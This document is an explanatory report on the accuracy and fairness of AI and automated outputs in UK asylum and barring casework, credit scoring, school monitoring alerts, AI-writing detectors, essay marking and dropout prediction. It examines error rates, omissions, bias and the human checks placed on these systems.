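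Sampling only a small share of the summaries makes almost no difference to the estimate of the overall failure rate. The precision of a random sample depends on its size, and 203 cases give nearly the same margin of error for 20,000 summaries as for 70,000. The small share matters for individual applicants, because nobody corrects the faults in summaries outside the sample. At a 22% failure rate, an expert would fail about 4,400 of 20,000 summaries, and the sample would have found 45 of them.

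A sample of this size also provides little evidence about smaller groups. If 5% of applicants came from one country, about 10 of the 203 summaries would be of their cases. A normal failure rate would give two failures among those 10 and double that rate would give four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The Home Office acknowledged in its evaluation that the pilot was too small to test for different outcomes across all characteristics, and recommended continuous monitoring.

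The most serious limitation is that, according to Illingworth, a summary cannot fail solely because it leaves out key facts, although the experts do score this. If so, a summary that omitted an applicant's account of torture could pass, and the 22% figure excludes some of the errors that a decision maker is least able to notice.

### Whether officials read the transcript

The Home Office's main answer to these concerns is that the summary is only an aid. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum: Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of a ministerial answer, states that decision makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. The department's quality checks also cover whether the decision maker considered every document. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that officials cannot use the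 tools in isolation and that the department will publish updated evaluations.

If officials follow the rule, an omission from the summary should do little damage, because they will find the fact in the transcript. The 23 minutes saved could be compatible with the rule, since officials often return to a case after a gap and can use a summary to refresh their memory without another full reading. But they could also have saved that time by skimming the transcript or skipping parts of it. The evaluation relied on staff's self-reported times and did not separate these explanations.

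It looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. Interviews are a weak test of this, because an official who never learned of a missing fact could not report that its absence had mattered. The Home Office has also set up an inbox where decision makers can report problems, and Illingworth counts only seven reports. Given 45 failures in a sample of 203, so few reports suggest that officials either don't notice most faults or don't report them. Some may correct small mistakes without reporting them.

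Working conditions make officials less likely to read the full text. In a survey by the borders inspectorate, 84% of decision makers believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. The inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions met the quality standard in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's own figure was 62%, and the target was 75%. About 42% of decision makers left within a year, typically after 11 months in the job. Newer staff may rely more on the summary, as newer call screeners did with a child welfare risk score.

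Facts can go missing before the summary is written. Tuckett describes interviews in which officials under time pressure asked applicants to limit their answers or failed to explore important facts. Even a perfect summary of such an interview would lack that information, and an official who checked the transcript would not find it there either. Applicants can correct the interview record, but according to Illingworth they cannot see the summary.

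Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the system faster. According to EIN, the group found that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing, the mix of claims and policy changes could all affect these numbers, so they do not refute the pilot's result, but they show that saving 23 minutes on one task does not necessarily shorten the wait for a decision.

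The policy search tool has a similar weakness and is monitored less. In its pilot it saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and users said 82% of their queries produced enough information and references. But a minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of the tool had stopped, according to EIN. An official may read one summary of what the applicant said and another of the country she fled, and an omission from either could make her account seem less credible. EIN also reported a warning from lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group that relying on summaries could lead officials to overlook relevant evidence.

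### Referrals to the Disclosure and Barring Service

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the UK lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Almost 110,000 people are on them. Employers and others send it referrals about people who may pose a risk, and a triage team reviews them first. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, quotes DBS's October 2026 transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. The tool attaches a summary to every referral submitted through the online portal, and the caseworker receives it when they first open the case.

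The tool is a pipeline of three models. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B describes images in words, Amazon's Titan model helps search the documents for relevant passages, and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B writes the summary. If the image model describes a photograph of an injury badly, or the search misses a page, the writing model cannot recover the lost information.

Unlike the Home Office's pilot, DBS's system cites the source document for each point in a summary, so a caseworker can check it quickly. The system also automatically checks whether each statement follows from the evidence and stays within the passages that the search found. These measures should catch many false statements, but Illingworth points out that they would not catch an omission, because a summary can be faithful to every passage the search found even if the search missed the most important page.

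DBS lists over-reliance as a risk in its own record. The remedies it lists are training, guidance, management oversight, quality checks and a rule that caseworkers must review the source material. It also says that triage staff still make all the decisions. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or three or four per person each working day. That gives them more time to read each case than staff in many welfare offices have, though some referrals may contain hundreds of pages.

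The service tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. It has not published an accuracy figure. Even if a random sample of 140 cases contained no serious omissions, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, or around 25 affected referrals a month.

If a summary wrongly makes someone look dangerous, the mistake has a good chance of coming to light, because DBS sends people the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond before it bars them. But if a summary omits something and makes a dangerous person look safe, DBS may close the case at triage, and that person has no reason to object.

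## Text-derived features in credit scoring

In credit scoring, the recipient of an intermediate output is usually another model, which cannot go back to the original document as an official who doubts a summary can. Lenders have long scored applicants on structured data such as income, debts and payment history. Researchers are now testing whether a language model can find useful information in what borrowers or loan officers write and pass it to the credit model as extra features. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers on the use of language models in credit risk. The main studies are experiments on past loans and ratings, so they are evidence of what such features could do, not of how lenders use them.

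### A risk score from a loan description

Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with investors online, let borrowers describe in their own words why they wanted a loan. In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024) studied 119,101 loans that had such descriptions and were made between 2008 and 2014. About 15% ended in default.

The upstream model was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers trained it on descriptions of loans with known outcomes to give new descriptions a default-risk score between 0 and 1. They passed this score to XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, along with eight ordinary features. These included income, debt, the amount requested and the borrower's FICO score, a standard US credit score. To keep the test fair, BERT scored only loans it had not seen in training.

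Adding the BERT text score improved the credit model slightly, raising its AUC from 0.6575 to 0.6644. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so the model put about seven more of every 1,000 such pairs in the right order. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The gain might be larger among all applicants, because Lending Club had already turned away the people it considered the worst risks.

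The published results imply that, with the text score, the share of good borrowers whom the model would have refused fell from about 43% to 40%. The share of defaulters it caught also fell, from 66% to 64%. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo warn that this trade-off could come from the way they tuned the models. For some borrowers, though, the score changed the model's prediction. One wanted to pay off a credit card used to buy a prosthetic limb that a health insurer would not cover. The model wrongly predicted a default without the text score and correctly predicted repayment with it.

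### Named traits as features

A single risk score does not show what in the text produced it. A lender can instead ask the language model for named traits. Earlier researchers measured simpler features, such as spelling errors, text length and emotional words, according to the review *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026). Yu, Bai and Chen (2023) had ChatGPT infer the "big five" personality traits from loan descriptions, and used the traits with structured data in a conventional credit model. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, see an advantage in this design because a lender can measure how much each trait affects a prediction. They also warn that a small change to the prompt can alter the numbers considerably, and that the language model may make things up.

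Naming a feature after a trait can also make it seem to measure more than it does. Half of the Lending Club descriptions had 24 words or fewer, which is very little evidence about anyone's personality. If a high conscientiousness rating predicts repayment, it may do so because it reflects tidy spelling, and nobody could tell this from the feature's name.

The text may also come from people other than the applicant. In *Long Text to Predictive Features* (2026), a language model guides a search for programs that turn long text into features. One of the paper's private credit datasets contains remarks about people from their contacts' address books. The text was de-identified and the address books were authorised, but a borrower is unlikely to know what a former colleague typed beside their name, or to be able to correct it. Using industrial data brings this work closer to practice, but it doesn't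 show that a lender has used the features on live applications.

### Rewriting a loan officer's assessment

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a language model rewrote text as input for another text model. The data came from a Chinese bank whose loan officers visited small businesses and wrote an assessment of each borrower, which underwriters used to decide on the loan. It covered 2,460 loans made between December 2008 and July 2009, 60 of which ended in default.

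The researchers pasted each assessment into the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, told it that the bank planned to lend, and asked for the factors that supported repayment and those that could lead to default. In the main version of the experiment, BERT turned the rewritten text into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combined these with 18 structured features to predict default.

| Information given to the credit model | AUC | Precision-recall score |
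|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | 0.616 | 0.086 |
| Structured data and officer's text | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| Structured data and ChatGPT's rewrite | 0.710 | 0.099 |
| Structured data and both texts | 0.738 | 0.253 |

The precision-recall score mainly rewards a model for putting actual defaulters at the very top of its risk list. The two measures give conflicting results on whether the rewriting helped. With the officers' text, the model gave a few defaulters very high risk scores but missed many others. The average rank of defaulters rose from 237th to 192nd out of 738 test loans when the model used ChatGPT's text, but it was worse at identifying the riskiest loans.

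Wu and colleagues estimate that using the rewritten text would usually bring in more profit than using the officers' text. The largest advantage, over 200,000 yuan, appeared when the bank rejected 350 to 380 of the 738 borrowers, but a bank is unlikely to reject half its borrowers when about one in 40 defaults. The officers' text was more profitable up to about 70 rejections, and the most profitable policies rejected fewer than 20 people. The researchers consider 70 to 165 rejections more realistic, and in that range using the rewritten text usually identified more defaulters.

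All these comparisons rest on a test set with only about 18 defaulters. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.71 therefore has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. The published intervals are much narrower because they describe the average of 5,000 resamples. Comparing two models on the same loans is more precise, but the 0.043 gain from rewriting could still be due to chance.

The choice of upstream model also mattered. Rewrites by GPT-4 gave an AUC of 0.718, while those by ChatGLM2 and Baichuan2, two Chinese models, gave 0.633. The officers' original text did better than the Chinese models' rewrites, so rewriting can lose useful information as well as add it. All four rewriting models date from 2023, and current ones might do better.

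### What the rewriting added and removed

The officers had written an average of 164 words about borrowers who later defaulted and 210 about those who repaid. ChatGPT reversed this pattern, writing 406 words about those who defaulted and 354 about those who repaid. It also used more negative language about both groups. In the text about borrowers who repaid, the share of words for negative emotions rose from 1.0% to 2.7%.

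In one of two published examples of these changes, an officer had deliberately valued a borrower's stock on the low side. ChatGPT listed the "conservative estimates" among the factors that could lead to default, so the officer's caution counted against the borrower, who in fact repaid. The prompt probably encouraged this, since it asked for reasons to expect a default even for borrowers with clean credit histories.

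The other borrower later defaulted. ChatGPT's rewrite said he had "a stable social status and some resources", which the published extract from the officer's assessment does not mention. The rewrite also left out the officer's finding that the money owed to his business matched what he had said. A downstream model that receives only the rewrite cannot compare the two texts, as an underwriter could have.

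The words "loan" and "repay" lowered the predicted risk in officers' text but raised it in ChatGPT's rewrites, where they often appeared in warnings. A bank that trained its credit model on officers' assessments and later gave it rewrites could therefore get worse predictions even if its borrowers had not changed. Wu and colleagues also suggest that ChatGPT softened the language about the riskiest borrowers, making them sound more like the others. That would explain the low precision-recall score, but they did not test it directly.

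### Estimates passed between GPT-4o and a conventional model

In an earlier experiment, Drinkall, Pierrehumbert and Zohren (*Forecasting Credit Ratings*, 2024) passed predictions in both directions between a language model and a conventional model. They predicted changes in US companies' credit ratings from financial data and the companies' own reports, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right about a third of the time.

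XGBoost was right 52.8% of the time with numerical data alone. When it also received GPT-4o's estimate from the reports and the probability GPT-4o assigned to that estimate, accuracy rose to 53.8%. Features from a much smaller language model worked just as well, at 53.9%.

The hand-over in the other direction, from XGBoost to GPT-4o, made GPT-4o much less accurate. GPT-4o was right 49.6% of the time when it read only the reports. When Drinkall and colleagues added XGBoost's estimate and probability to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 32.3%, about the same as guessing. Copying XGBoost's estimate would have given 52.8%. The two models had different strengths, since at least one of them was right in 69.9% of cases, but neither hand-over made much use of this.

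GPT-4o is now an old model, so its trouble with a numerical estimate is mainly of historical interest. Wu and colleagues later found that adding text to structured data improved predictions in most of their tests, though they had only 60 defaults to work with. *LendNova* (2026) gives a language model raw credit-bureau records instead of hand-made features, and presents the result as a demonstration of feasibility. Research on combining classifiers with language models continues, for example in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026), which concerns loan defaults.

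### Writing style as a stand-in for education or origin

A credit model that reads an applicant's own words may penalise people for how they write. The five descriptions with the highest BERT scores were mostly poorly written, with mistakes such as "everthing" and "alway", while the five with the lowest scores were generally more polished. One borrower in each group defaulted. These ten extreme cases are weak evidence, and across the whole dataset higher scores did go with more defaults.

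One borrower explained, in English with many errors, that they were three months behind on a loan after paying to send their mother's body to Nicaragua. The BERT score of 0.686 was the decisive factor in the credit model's correct prediction of default. But the missed payments, the other debts and the grammar could all have contributed to that score, and the study does not separate their effects.

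Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo found that shorter and simpler texts tended to receive higher risk scores. The risk score's correlation with text length (−0.20) was stronger than its correlation with the FICO score (−0.13), though both are weak. They did not test whether the score treated people differently by gender or ethnicity, and they regard this as an obstacle to real use. Harm to people with less schooling or a different first language is therefore plausible but unmeasured. A researcher could test for it with counterfactual pairs, correcting the grammar of each description without changing the facts, then comparing the scores. If many lenders shared one text model, they could all misjudge the same applicant in the same way.

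In the Chinese study the writing style was the loan officer's, so the officer's biases could affect the score. Phrases such as "good impression" and "strong willingness" were among those that most reduced the predicted risk. If officers found some people more trustworthy because of their accent or background, the model would turn that impression into a lower risk score. The final model did not use the bank's record of each borrower's ethnicity, but an officer's wording could still carry some of the same information. Wu and colleagues did not test for this, and 60 defaults would have been too few to usefully compare error rates between groups.

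### Counting the same fact twice

Applicants often write about information the credit model already uses. One Lending Club borrower mentioned strong credit scores and earnings of more than $250,000 a year, but FICO score and income were already features in the model.

Suppose a late payment doubles the odds of default from 1:9 to 2:9, raising the probability from 10% to 18%. The applicant also mentions the late payment in the description, which produces a text score that would double the odds again. A lender who treated the two as separate evidence would count the same late payment twice and reach odds of 4:9, or a 31% probability.

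A model trained on a text score and other borrower data together can avoid counting the same information twice. Adding the BERT score to an XGBoost model reduced the model's reliance on income and debt, which suggests that the score overlapped with them. Researchers have measured some overlap, but not double counting. The risk of double counting is greater if a lender adds a text score to an existing points system without recalculating the other points.

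Even without double counting, the overlap makes decisions harder to explain. A low income may affect the decision partly through the text score. If the borrower asks for the reason, the lender could then point to the description when the actual reason was the income it mentioned.

### Applicants who change their wording

Applicants can easily change a loan description, and they can now ask a chatbot to write it. If they learn which descriptions score well, a feature derived from that text may stop measuring what it measured in the training data.

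Suppose that 850 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 150 would default. At first, 60% of those who would repay write tidy descriptions, compared with 40% of those who would default. The default rate is 10.5% among tidy writers and 20.9% among the rest, so the lender treats untidy writing as a warning. Then a template spreads online. Among the untidy writers, two thirds of those who would default adopt it, because they are desperate for a loan, but only a quarter of those who would repay do. The default rate rises to 16.8% among tidy writers and falls to 10.5% among the rest. Until the lender retrains its model, it will penalise the safer group.

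This example is invented, and none of the credit experiments measured how applicants respond once they know about a feature. There is some evidence that wording can persuade lenders without predicting repayment. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo cite a study of two European lending platforms in which features of the text affected a borrower's chance of getting a loan but not their chance of default. In another study they cite, investors valued borrowers' texts but could be misled by them. Companies also have a reason to write favourably about themselves, which Drinkall and colleagues list as a limitation of their data.

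### Language models that explain credit scores

A credit model's output can also go to a language model that writes an explanation for the applicant. US law requires lenders to give reasons for certain credit decisions, and a list of each feature's numerical contribution to the score means little to most applicants. A fluent explanation is useful only if it gives the factors that actually determined the score.

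Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested this with Lending Club data. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 24 features, then ranked the features by their contribution to each borrower's prediction. For XGBoost they used SHAP, a common method that splits a prediction into the amount each feature contributed. Three language models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then produced rankings for 500 borrowers.

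When the prompt included the correct ranking, the language models reproduced it with one error in 3,000 outputs. The error changed late payments in the past two years to the past two months, which could matter a great deal to an applicant. But the models only had to copy a list of feature names, so the task did not test whether they could write a paragraph without adding a false cause or reversing the direction of an effect.

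Without the ranking, the language models saw the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four most important features. On average, they got between 6% and 23% of the four right. Picking four of the 24 features at random would get about 17% right, so some models did worse than chance. None of the 2,994 valid answers contained all four correct features. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the averages to between 18% and 52%, but only 21 of 3,000 answers were fully correct.

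Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on general ideas about credit risk instead of the particular model's calculations. Such explanations can sound reasonable but mislead applicants. An applicant might spend a year reducing their debts because the letter mentioned them, then be refused again because the real reason was a run of recent credit enquiries. SHAP rankings are also only one way to describe how a complex model reached its prediction, so an explanation that agrees with them can still be wrong.

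The language model should therefore receive the credit model's calculated reasons and only put them into words. But if one of those reasons is a text score, even a faithful explanation could show only that the loan description raised the predicted risk, not which words raised it or whether the problem was a missed payment or a spelling mistake.

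## Automated marks and alerts in schools and universities

Schools run software that scans messages pupils meant only for their friends and flags possible risks. AI-writing detectors score essays on how likely it is that a machine wrote them, and automated markers grade essays. The harm from a wrong output depends heavily on what happens next. A false alert could lead to a talk with a counsellor or a night in jail.

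### Alerts from pupils' messages

Thousands of US school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they may hurt themselves or others. Vendors seldom publish how often their alerts are wrong, so outsiders depend on districts' own counts. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework.

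Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also reported nudity in a photography class's pictures and deleted them from the students' Google Drives. Some students had copies on their own devices and used them to show that the alert was wrong. Without those copies, staff might have had little evidence except the alert. The district later changed the software's settings to reduce false alerts.

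The two-thirds figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the false positive rate, and it does not show how many pupils in danger the software missed. School officials say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If so, several hundred needless checks may be acceptable.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 messages contains a real threat, and that the software catches 90% of real threats and has a false positive rate of 1%. For 100,000 messages, the results are:

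| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are real, or about 8%. If real threats were ten times rarer, software with the same error rates would catch 9 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real.

In Lawrence, officials took roughly a third of alerts seriously. That share is much higher than 8%, but the two percentages measure different things, because an alert can be worth a conversation without being a real threat.

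### A counsellor's check or a police referral

In the example, if a counsellor spent ten minutes on each alert, the 999 false alarms would take about 167 hours. That would strain an understaffed school, but most pupils would lose little. Some staff see a benefit. In *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a Value the Markets report on one district, a high school counsellor said that alerts let her get to know pupils she might not have met. Nearly 2,200 pupils in that district, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year, including one who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Even a gentle check intrudes on privacy, though, and a group of students has sued the Lawrence district over what they call "drag-net searches", according to the Lawrence Journal-World.

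If the school instead referred every alert to the police, officers would question pupils over 999 harmless messages to act on 90 real threats. This could still be right if failing to refer a real threat were more than about 11 times as bad as a wrongful referral (999 ÷ 90). Many parents would say a school shooting is far more than 11 times as bad.

However, the school could have a counsellor read each conversation first. Suppose the counsellor correctly dismisses 95% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 5% of the real threats. The police would then receive about 50 false alarms and 85 or 86 real threats, so 63% of referrals would be real. The check would prevent about 949 wrongful referrals, but it would miss four or five real threats and delay the response to the others. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how well the counsellor judges, which a school could measure.

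The law sometimes leaves little room for such a check. A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. That August, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her complexion and called her "Mexican". When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. The chat ran through her school email account, which Gaggle monitored, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

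Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment". He said the product is meant to find warning signs before the police need to be involved. But a school that takes the Tennessee law literally has to call the police at the point where he would want a conversation.

Alerts can also lead to compulsory medical examinations. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these hospitalisations may have saved a life, but it isn't clear from the totals how many were necessary. A lawyer for the Southern Poverty Law Center said that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

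When a person cancels a false alert, the cancellation also has to reach the people already responding. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* describes a case in Baltimore County in October 2025 in which a camera system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. School officials cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Police came anyway, some with guns drawn, according to a lawsuit by four students.

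### How AI-writing detectors treat different writers

Many AI-writing detectors measure how predictable a text's words are to a language model, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Others learn the difference from examples of human and machine writing. A small vocabulary or a formulaic style can make a student's writing more predictable, so a detector can mistake it for machine-written text.

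In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which non-native speakers take. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that false flags fell sharply when ChatGPT replaced the non-native writers' words with more native-sounding ones. A student who used AI to polish an essay could therefore look less suspicious than one who worked alone. But the sample was small, and detectors have changed since.

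Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, ran four newer detectors at their default thresholds on essays by US school pupils. The shares of human-written essays that the detectors wrongly flagged were:

| Detector | English learners | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| RADAR | 37% | 35% |
| E5-small | 80% | 76% |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% |

All four detectors flagged honest essays by English learners more often than those by other pupils, but the overall error rates are more alarming than the gaps between the two groups. Even Desklib, the best of the four, flagged about one in seven honest essays by pupils who were not English learners.

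The choice of threshold may explain part of this. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays, partly from the same collection. They set each detector's threshold using a separate sample of essays. With these thresholds, Desklib showed almost no gap between English learners and others. The threshold that comes with a detector a university buys can therefore affect who gets flagged.

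Most of the 16 detectors flagged English learners more often, usually by a small margin, but the differences were larger for some combinations of traits. Seven detectors wrongly flagged non-white English learners significantly more often than other pupils, while only one did so for white English learners. But the sample had 9,443 essays by non-white learners and only 1,221 by white learners, so a real difference was harder to detect in the white group. Better detectors tended to be less biased. Six of the 16 did worse than guessing on a benchmark of human and machine essays, which makes them unsuitable for universities.

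*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) also found large differences between detectors. It tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed, and false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After native speakers edited the manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. Paying for a proofreader could therefore make a student more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on which detector the university uses. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so its results concern style and not the gap between the two groups.

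Some detectors seem able to keep error rates low. An audit by Jabarian and Imas, cited in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), found that one commercial system could still detect AI writing with false positives limited to 0.5%, while open detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for machine text. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers. It makes sense for a university to test, on its own students' writing, the exact product and threshold it plans to use.

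### From a detector's score to a misconduct case

Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can show a tutor the source a student copied, an AI detector gives only a verdict and a probability. Neither the tutor nor the student can check its evidence, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. The student then has to prove that no machine wrote the essay, which is difficult without drafts.

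An honest student's risk of a false flag also grows with each essay. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a student who submits 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. Most students may never receive a flag while a few receive several. A misconduct panel could easily take the second flag as confirmation of the first, when both came from the same writing habit.

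A tutor who rereads flagged work may not notice that the flag is false. In Stowe and colleagues' study, three expert annotators were right between 45% and 53% of the time, about the same as guessing, though they showed no significant bias against any group. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study in which five people who used language models daily made only one error on 300 articles. A university that relies on staff to catch false flags should find out how accurate they are.

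Evidence from outside the text would be more useful. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* suggests keystroke logs or recordings of the writing session, and institution-wide rules instead of decisions by individual instructors. Asking a student to explain the essay or show earlier versions takes perhaps half an hour, while an automatic mark of zero could keep an honest student from earning a degree. The experiments on detectors measured flags, not misconduct findings, so they don't show how often a false flag leads to a penalty.

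### Disparities in automated marks

Automated markers produce scores that people are used to treating as measurements. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained the open model Gemma-3-27B on 480 marked essays and had it mark 12,100 TOEFL essays by native speakers of 11 languages. Human raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The model chose the same band for 77.8% of them and was almost never more than one band away. But within every band, it gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages.

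Some of that difference could reflect the quality of the essays. Each band covers several marks, and the human raters placed 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of Japanese speakers' essays, so the German speakers' essays in the medium band may also have been nearer its top. Comparing the raters' exact marks would show how much of the gap came from the model, but those marks are not public.

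GPT-4o may respond to signs of a writer's background in an essay even when nobody has told it that background. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o gave a definite answer about a writer's first-language background, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, it made larger errors when marking non-native speakers' work if it had identified their background correctly. Essays with many signs of a first language may just be harder to mark, so this does not prove that recognising the writers caused the errors.

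Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *BRIDGE the Gap* that marking models gave high-scoring English learners lower marks on the California Science Test than human raters had. High-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of the data. A model trained to reduce its average error gains almost nothing from marking these few answers correctly, and it can come to treat native speakers' phrasing as a sign of scientific knowledge.

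Wang and colleagues measure how much a model widens an existing gap in the share of pupils who receive a high mark:

bias amplification = gap in the model's marks − gap in the human marks

This equals the difference between the groups in wrongly raised marks plus the difference in wrongly lowered marks:

bias amplification = (raised, others − raised, learners) + (lowered, learners − lowered, others)

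Here each error is a share of the whole group, unlike the false positive and false negative rates defined earlier.

Suppose human raters give a high mark to 20% of other pupils and 4% of English learners, a gap of 16 percentage points. The model wrongly lowers the marks of 3% of the other pupils and wrongly raises those of another 3%, so their rate stays at 20%. It wrongly lowers the marks of 2% of English learners and wrongly raises those of 0.5%, so their rate falls to 2.5%. The gap is now 17.5 points. The bias amplification is 1.5 points, the sum of the group differences in wrongly raised marks (3 − 0.5) and wrongly lowered marks (2 − 3).

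The model gave a lower mark to half of the English learners who had earned a high one, compared with 15% of the other pupils who had. If a school required a high mark for its advanced science class, half of the qualified English learners would not get in. To reduce the bias, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite other pupils' high-scoring answers in the style of English learners, then added the rewritten answers to the training data. This worked about as well as adding real answers from English learners.

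### Essay scores in university admissions

Some US universities now use AI to help assess applications. Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. Two people used to score each applicant's essays on a 12-point scale, and a third joined if their scores differed by more than four points. Now, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI model score each essay, and a second person reads it if their scores differ by more than two points. Staff make all final decisions.

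This design is fairly careful, because a mistake by the model alone will often just prompt another human reading. The risk is greater when the person and the model make the same mistake. Suppose an essay deserves 9 points, but the reader gives it 6 because of its unidiomatic English. A score of 9 from the model would bring in a second reader, but a score of 7 from a model with the same bias would not. Agreement between the two scores is reassuring only if the reader and the model tend to make different mistakes. Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but the FAQs don't include the results.

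Other universities use AI outputs less transparently. The University of North Carolina says that AI programs provide "data points" about applicants' essays and transcripts, and that trained staff evaluate every application, according to Fortune (2025). An earlier report said that the university used AI to assess grammar and writing style. The university has no published rule for how staff use a grammar score, so applicants cannot tell whether the score affected their decision. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that the California Institute of Technology is also adopting AI in admissions.

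The marking experiments measure only marks, not how many students lose a place because of a biased score. On a scale with half-point steps, an average disadvantage of 0.1 could mean that one student in five loses half a point. As with a wrong risk flag, losing half a point would change the decision only for students close to the cut-off.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), one of the few school risk scores that can be compared with years of outcomes. It used conventional models and structured records instead of text. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils who received scores at about age 13 or 14.

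DEWS estimated each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 features such as test scores, family income and race. It then added and subtracted a margin of error, usually about 0.03, and compared the results with a threshold of 0.785. A pupil was "high risk" if the upper figure was below the threshold, "low risk" if the lower figure was above it, and "moderate risk" otherwise. DEWS labelled 11% of pupils high risk each year, those with a score below about 0.755.

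The labels sorted pupils well, but most pupils labelled "high risk" still graduated on time. The on-time graduation rate was nearly 97% for low-risk pupils, 83% for moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% for high-risk pupils.

The scores also differed by race. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-white pupils around 0.6. Both scores lead to a high-risk label, so a school that used only the labels would have treated these pupils alike, but one that ranked pupils by score would have helped the white pupils first.

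School counsellors mainly used the predictions to decide which new high school pupils to look at first. The state recommended starting with the high-risk group but did not require it. About two thirds of districts logged on regularly. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score and did not systematically record what help pupils received. Educators told The Markup (2023) that they had little training on how the system made its predictions, and students called the high-risk label stigmatising.

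Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label helped by comparing pupils just below and just above the high-risk cut-off. These pupils were almost identical except for their labels, so a difference in graduation rates would probably come from the label. Being labelled high risk instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large gain, about equal to the difference between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2-point fall to an 11.6-point rise, so the true effect could have been zero.

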